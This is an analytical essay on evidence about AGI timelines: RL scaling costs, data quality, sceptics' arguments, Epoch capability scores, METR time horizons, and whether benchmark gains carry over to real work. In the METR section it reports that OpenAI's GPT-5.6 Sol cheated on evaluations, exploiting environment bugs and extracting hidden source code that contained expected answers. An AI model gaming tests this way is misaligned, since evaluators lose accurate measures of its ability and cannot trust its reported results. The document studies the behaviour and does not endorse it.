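4. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time reasoning, so one GPT-sized step through RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits the estimate in the second step. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

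Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2025 to reinforcement learning (RL) starting from almost nothing. Increasing RL spending tenfold, from 1% of the cost of pre-training to 10%, raises the total training cost by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap RL. After that, companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs more on every use and, in Ord's view, gives a model more time rather than more intelligence.

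Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both Ord's estimate and his conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees that longer reasoning is often a more efficient way to raise scores than more RL. But it points out that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with most of their axis numbers missing. The slope also depends on the training method. In a study of RL at much smaller scales, one method had more than twice the slope of another.

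Epoch AI also argues that high run-time costs don't last, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5–10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend.

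Prices have continued to fall with newer releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost per task. On another OpenAI test, it scored 6.2 points higher while producing 22% fewer tokens. These self-reported figures are some evidence against the view that future gains must come mainly from longer reasoning.

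OpenAI's improvement doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how much ability RL compute adds, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute, or what kind, produced it. The falling price of an existing ability also doesn't show what the next one will cost. A task that costs $50,000 today may cost $5,000 next year, while the first model able to do something harder costs $500,000 to run. Cheaper reasoning would extend what the best models can do only if the savings also applied to the largest models, and some of the savings come from replacing a large model with a small one.

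### Better data

Companies have also improved the text they train models on. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) compares these improvements with those in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, took one public training recipe, covering a model's architecture and training settings, and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 arithmetic operations per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. They then calculated how much less compute the newer text or recipe needed to match the score of the older one.

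Data from 2025 cut the computing power needed 12-fold compared with data from 2019, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold cut expected if the two gains multiplied.

The experiment probably overstates the role of data in the largest models. Ord estimates that pre-training a recent frontier model takes around 10^25 operations, a million times the largest budget that Patel and Han used. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they can store less. Many design improvements matter because they stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment with small runs can't detect.

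Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the simple argument from scaling laws. If much of the gain from added compute came from cleaner text, that gain may shrink once the cleaning is done. Most of Patel and Han's text collections were selected from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Text written by models might extend the supply, but the experiment didn't test that. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it. Globaia reports that METR looked at Anthropic's research in October 2026 and saw no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this finding.

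### The sceptics' case

The broadest statement of doubt comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025 in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. It asked whether scaling would be enough and did not ask for a date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 could have answered "very unlikely".

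Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument to Patel that November. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted an age of research from 2026. He thought another 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). LeCun has long made the stronger claim that language models of any size are the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

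The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the gains from adding computing power have already begun to shrink. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, an observed trend that eventually stopped holding. As evidence, he said that Meta's Llama 4 had fallen "off the curve" and that OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 was "just okay".

### The record since

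The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best single measure for checking these claims. It combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

| Model | Release | ECI | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | Yes |
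| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Yes |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points either way. The best score has risen in a straight line over time, but companies used more compute each year, so each additional point could still require much more compute than the last.

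Scores on some of the hardest tests rose even faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The second score is for a revised set of problems, so the two may not be exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the gap. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

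This contradicts Marcus's claim that progress was fading. He was right about Llama 4, whose Maverick version scored 133 on the index in April 2025, nearly 12 points behind a Google model released days earlier. But that was one company's failure. GPT-5 fell short of the expectations OpenAI had set, yet it was roughly on the trend line.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher because OpenAI put more effort into the training that follows pre-training, on a smaller model. Neither Marcus, citing its reception, nor optimists, citing its score, can therefore use GPT-5 to show whether more compute still works.

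Nobody has tested the central claim in the AAAI survey, because since early 2025 companies have not only added compute but also changed how they use RL, how they prepare data and how long models reason. If AGI arrives in 2028, the 76% will say that new methods were needed, and others will reply that these were refinements of current approaches. Sutskever's prediction about a 100-fold increase is also untested, because no company has published the result of scaling a recent model 100-fold while keeping everything else the same.

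Evidence on how well models generalise is mixed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on a simulated robot-control test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and that its skill extends to tasks it was not explicitly trained for. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on tasks companies train them for. But Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, still describes GPT-6 as narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) complains that it can't do the work of his video editor. Neither observation tests Sutskever's claim, which is about how a model compares with a person who has had the same amount of practice.

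Marcus's forecast that AGI won't arrive this decade is also still unresolved. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) adopts a definition of AGI from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It requires physical skill as well as every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics. A system that met LEAP's definition of AGI might not meet this one.

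### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An obvious question to forecast is whether any model will reach 180 on the ECI by the end of 2027. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 166, the best score would reach about 184 by then at the current pace, or about 175 at half that pace. A low score would be evidence against the view that the trend will hold, but a high score would do less to settle the dispute because it wouldn't show whether compute or better methods had produced the gain. Many sceptics also expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so they may agree with optimists about whether a model will reach 180.

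More revealing evidence would come from experiments that hold something fixed:

- A company could train two models with the same methods and sources of data, giving one 100 times the compute, and test both in fields that neither had practised. Large gains across those fields would undermine Sutskever's prediction. Gains confined to mathematics and coding would support it.
- A company could publish RL results with the actual amounts of compute, including runs in which RL cost more than pre-training. If a tenfold increase still bought no more than a threefold increase in reasoning length, Ord's estimate would hold where it matters most.
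- An evaluator could give successive models the same number of tokens for each task. If scores kept rising, the models would be getting more out of each step. If scores stalled, longer reasoning would explain most of the recent gains.
- An evaluator could also compare the benefit that a model gets from ten times the tokens with the benefit that a skilled person gets from ten times as long. Ord has since raised this question. If people gain much more from the extra time, long projects will stay expensive for AI even as short tasks become cheap.

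## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

Most of the evidence for rapid AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that a program or an expert can mark. But every definition of AGI refers to work that people do. Forecasters who use benchmark scores to argue for an early date therefore rely on an inference with four premises:

1. AI models will soon match experts on the tests.
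2. The tasks in the tests resemble the tasks in the job.
3. A high mark means that the result would be useful to the person who asked for it.
4. A model that succeeds at short tasks can combine them into long jobs without its errors piling up.

If all four hold, a model that solves the tests can soon do the job. Few people now dispute the first. In Asterisk's 2025 article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters and two prominent sceptics, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, agreed that AI would probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this would be weak evidence about jobs, because a model could beat people at fixing a set list of software bugs and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* forecasters agreed there is a gap but thought it was smaller.

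### How METR builds a time horizon

The benchmark result that forecasters cite most is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group calculates it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
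2. It runs each AI model six times on every task. A program scores the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's probability of success as a function of the task's length.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, roughly METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Then b is about 0.83, and the curve predicts a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 24% chance on a 64-hour task. If the same curve held for very easy tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons,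 because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
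| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. That month, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) already considered that much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

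### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

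The curve magnifies small differences in success rate. With the slope in the example above, a model that solved 70% of 16-hour tasks rather than 50% would have a horizon of about 45 hours rather than 16. In a group of five tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Shorter tasks also affect the fit and reduce the jump in the estimated horizon, but METR can't learn much from them about performance on 40-hour tasks.

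OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how bad this can get. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports what METR got from the same runs under different rules:

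| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the suspect runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so almost nothing was left to constrain the upper end of the curve. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

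Measurement errors affect the growth rate of METR's time horizons less than they affect any single horizon. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling error that had inflated recent models' horizons, cutting them by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that affects every task alike shifts all the horizons together, so their growth rate stays the same. The growth rate might change, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

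*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that a logistic fit almost guarantees a continued exponential trend whenever a new model solves one more task. That is a good reason to give little weight to how straight the line is, but it doesn't explain why new models keep solving tasks that earlier ones failed.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November, it published the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Longer tasks make it easier to tell strong models apart, but length alone doesn't show that a task resembles anyone's job.

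### Whether the tasks resemble the work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that people and models start with the same information, while most professional work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold, in which case a 16-hour horizon would correspond to less than two hours of an expert's normal work.

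The tasks also leave out much of what makes work hard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and few of them have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can't debug an unfamiliar program in a clean test is unlikely to manage it in a messy company. Rising scores therefore indicate that one obstacle is being removed, though they don't show how many are left.

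A better test is to give AI to people doing their normal jobs. METR did this in the first half of 2025 for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

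Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The models in the trial had benchmark horizons of around an hour or less, so there was no reason to expect them to do two-hour tasks alone, but people were surprised that they didn't even help. The developers already knew their code extremely well, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting and correcting output. The trial had few participants and provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. Its most lasting result may be the mismatch between perceived and measured speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

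METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

By then, however, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably tasks where AI would have helped most, so the study is likely to understate the benefit. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, though it still shows that a model can score well on benchmarks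 without speeding up an expert's work.

### Whether the scoring captures usefulness

Automated graders usually score code by running it against a set of tests. Software maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids breaking anything the tests don't cover. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the repositories in its developer trial. The model's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR examined was ready to merge into the project.

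METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from bugs in real open-source projects, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, as well as human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, without being told which were by AI. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the automated tests. But maintainers are inconsistent, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. After METR adjusted for this, the models' success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

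That study, which tested models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, shows that a 50% score on the tests would be a bad estimate of how often a maintainer could accept the code without further changes. It doesn't show that half the code was worthless. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise the code, and some of the rejected work may have needed just a few minutes of changes.

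Outside software, the two best-known tests of paid work gave very different results within weeks of each other. One is OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other work for 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compare each model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

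The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover fields including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of the deliverables and missing or incomplete pieces in more than a third.

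| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Judgement | Which of two outputs is better? | Would a client accept the whole project? |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% |

Some of this difference is due to the kind of work. The freelance projects involve much more video, audio and three-dimensional design, which language models handle badly, so the low score doesn't mean that AI could do only 2.5% of office work. The projects are also longer, and one missing file can ruin an otherwise good project. GDPval is more favourable to AI because its tasks explain at the start what the client wants, and working that out may be the hardest part of a job. Later GDPval scores show that models rapidly got better at well-described assignments.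 The freelance index's launch score predates those gains, so it can't show how wide the gap is today.

METR's November update provides newer evidence about judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for AGI forecasts because they show that the gap persisted after 2025, in models from the same period as the saturated coding benchmarks. But two tasks in one field can't establish how good models' judgement is in general, and the researchers may have set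 a standard for useful evaluations that few people outside METR could meet.

Harder benchmarks don't automatically fix the scoring problem. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering chip design, law, finance and eight other valuable fields, on which the best model scored 12%. Even if a future model scored 90%, whether a law firm could rely on it would still depend on how well the marking matched what the firm's clients need.

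### Whether errors compound over long jobs

Checking can greatly affect how reliably a model completes a long job. Suppose a job has ten stages and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will finish the whole job correctly about 11% of the time. If someone catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the chance of failure at each stage falls to 2%, and the whole job comes out right about 82% of the time.

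In METR's data, success rates fall more gradually with task length than they would under the simplest version of compounding, in which a model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Under that assumption, a model with a 50% chance of success on 16-hour tasks would have an 80% chance on 5-hour tasks and a 6% chance on 64-hour tasks. The fitted curve in the earlier example gives 80% at 3 hours and 24% at 64 hours. The decline is more gradual because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

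Running a model again won't help with a stage of a long job that it always fails. A project with 50 stages may need a person for only two of them, but it can't be finished without that person. Human supervision can then be worth far more than the hours it takes.

Large software projects show how much AI can do under supervision. In 2026, AI agents did most of the work of porting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Ports suit AI unusually well because the old version specifies what the new one should do, and existing tests can reveal many mistakes. The project is strong evidence that errors don't always overwhelm an AI system on a large job, but much weaker evidence about jobs where nobody has written down the goal in advance.

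Even people who expect AGI soon think AI may remain unreliable. In the Asterisk essay, both camps said they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight on an ordinary website. They expected AI to succeed on average but occasionally to fail in ways that no travel agent would. Such failures may not matter much when a person can easily check the result, but they can keep a company from using AI for unattended work.

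### More code and fewer extra releases

By mid-2026, AI was clearly increasing the amount of code that developers produced. A July 2026 study of 802 developers (He et al.) found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. METR's first trial had found a slowdown, but with older tools and far fewer people. The two studies also measured different things. METR timed how long developers took to finish a task, while a count of pull requests can rise because developers finish more work, split it into smaller pieces, or attempt minor changes that weren't worth making without AI.

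Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each unit of coding activity led to less than half as many releases as before.

A bottleneck could produce this result. Releasing software also requires deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what breaks. If writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the time per release would fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of its old value, and releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% unless AI also sped up the other steps.

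The same numbers have less discouraging explanations. Each release might contain more improvements. Developers may have started projects they haven't finished yet. Some of the new software may be for internal use, so it wouldn't appear in public release counts. Downloads also tend to understate progress, since doubling the number of apps doesn't double the time people have to use them. The study shows that coding activity greatly overstates the rise in finished public software, but not that the extra code was useless.

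### A lag or a different skill

People who expect early AGI can read all these results as a delay. On this view, messy work needs more of the same abilities as benchmark tasks, so performance on it improves later. Naam estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal research tasks. That gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months if horizons double every four months and nearly three years if they double every seven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports progress on real tasks, with its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October.

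Sceptics think real work differs in kind from benchmark tasks. Training works best where a program can check the answer, so models improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. Scores could keep doubling while the ability to choose a worthwhile goal, or to notice that the instructions are wrong, improves much more slowly. Naam argues that real-world horizons inside OpenAI are growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would mean that real-world performance falls further behind each month rather than following the same curve later.

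Revenue hasn't settled the matter either. In a 2026 exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast in *AI 2027*, and argued that customers pay for real capabilities. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter, agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but found it low for models as capable as their benchmark scores implied. It could be low because the models can't do the work or because firms haven't learned to use them, and revenue figures don't show which.

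The two views make different predictions for 2027:

| Evidence | If real work lags behind | If the tests measure a different skill |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' reviews of code that passes its tests | The 24-point gap shrinks with each new generation of models | The gap stays about as wide on new tasks of similar difficulty |
| Whole freelance projects | Acceptance rises steeply, including in fields where companies do little targeted training | Gains are largest where a program can check the result |
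| AI-designed evaluations | METR's researchers start to find some useful | Few or none are useful, even as coding horizons grow |
| Software releases | Growth in releases begins to catch up with growth in coding | Coding activity rises again with little change in releases |

The maintainers' reviews are the easiest of these tests to interpret, because the same people can judge both scores on the same code. Releases are the hardest, because the figures would look the same whether the firm was slow to reorganise or the model had poor judgement. A mixed result is also quite possible. Models might learn to write code that maintainers accept, since there are plenty of examples to learn from, but still be unable to design an evaluation that METR wants to run. That would support early dates for the automated coder and later ones for AGI.

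## Knowledge that cannot be written down or scored

If AI learns to write acceptable code long before it can design a useful evaluation, the reason may be that designing evaluations takes more tacit knowledge. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for instance, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

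The economist David Autor used this observation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs had been hard to automate. With traditional software, a programmer has to spell out every step of a task before a computer can do it. People can spell out the steps of bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, so machines took over much of that work, mostly in mid-paying jobs. Nobody could write such steps for persuading a client, managing a team or cleaning a cluttered hotel room, so jobs like these remained at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale.

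### Three different obstacles

In debates about AI, people often use "tacit knowledge" for three obstacles that have different remedies:

- Unwritten skill is know-how that nobody has put into words, such as a biologist's ability to see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. A model might still learn it from enough pictures or recordings.
- Private knowledge exists only inside one firm. It includes why one customer gets a special price, or which part of an old program breaks whenever someone edits it. Some of it is in emails and documents that the firm could give a model.
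- Slow judgement means decisions whose quality nobody can check for months or years, such as which research question deserves a year's work. A model can read about thousands of these decisions without finding out which were good.

Private knowledge is the weakest of the three reasons to expect AGI late, because newly hired experts lack it too and learn it on the job. It would delay AGI only if models couldn't do the same. Slow judgement is the hardest to get around, because collecting more records doesn't show which decisions were right.

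### The argument for a long delay

The case for late AGI has three premises:

1. Much of what experts know is in no record that an AI company can train on.
2. Models gain skill by imitating records or by practising tasks that a program can score.
3. Most jobs depend heavily on skills for which companies have neither good records nor automatic scores.

If these are true, models will lag behind people in most jobs even after they surpass them in mathematics and coding.

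Patel defended a version of this argument in an August 2026 podcast debate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel thinks AI learns a skill only from well-specified, checkable examples of it, though it can then combine skills in modestly new ways. Patel doubted that AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without data from the world they worked in.

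Mowshowitz replies that nobody had checkable examples of an AI doing what today's AI does. Models must have learned from simpler and less similar examples. Premise 3 depends on how dissimilar the examples can be before learning fails, which is unclear. Few jobs have enough examples if a model needs examples of diplomacy to learn diplomacy, but many more do if it can learn most of the skill from history books, negotiation exercises and ordinary conversation.

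Autor had already noticed a weakness in the first premise, which is that machine learning doesn't need anyone to state the rules. Nobody has written adequate rules for recognising a cat, but a neural network can learn to do it from labelled photographs. Writers can't fully explain what makes a paragraph clear either, but language models learned from the paragraphs themselves. So among the skills people can't explain, the premise holds only for those that leave too little trace in what people write, say or make for a model to learn from.

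Companies are also paying to create records that didn't exist. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a data industry worth about $10 billion that builds practice tasks for AI. For example, a data firm pays a specialist in cross-border company buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments and train models in them.

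Polanyi's problem returns when an expert writes the scoring criteria, because the criteria contain only what the expert can put into words. The expert could instead compare finished pieces of work and say which is better, without giving reasons. That would capture more of the skill, but every judgement would take expert time. Mathematics and code avoid the problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking an answer in these fields is easier than finding one, so AI can generate its own practice problems and keep the solutions that pass.

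### Customer support and the habits of good workers

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on unstated skill is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant was trained on past support chats, with data on which agents were top performers, and it suggested replies that agents could use or ignore.

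Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced and skilled workers gained very little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Nobody had to write down the best agents' habits as rules, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI spread those habits to the rest, and they found some support for this in the text of the chats.

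This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a skill nobody has put into words. But chat support is an unusually favourable case, because the company already had a full written record of the work and could soon see whether a customer's problem was solved. The assistant also did little for the workers it had learned most from. The study shows that AI can bring weaker workers closer to the best ones, but it doesn't show that AI can do the best workers' job without them.

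### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work should be a harder case, since beginners usually learn it by working beside someone experienced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

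Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27% and superforecasters 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and could easily have missed a real benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For each of 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far.

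The result initially appears to support the argument from tacit knowledge. Models that did well on written biology tests did little to improve people's lab work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique better by watching someone than by reading about it.

The trial shows that the models' good test scores didn't make novices competent in 2025, but tacit knowledge explains only some of the failure. Growing human cells was the task that people expected to be hard because of its tacit skills, including sterile handling and judging cells by eye. Yet 55% of participants managed it without AI and 69% with it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The models were least useful in assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models are likely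 to get that kind of written, checkable knowledge right.

It also tested whether AI could coach people in manual skills. LEAP's definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical occupations, so a model could meet it without being able to teach pipetting.

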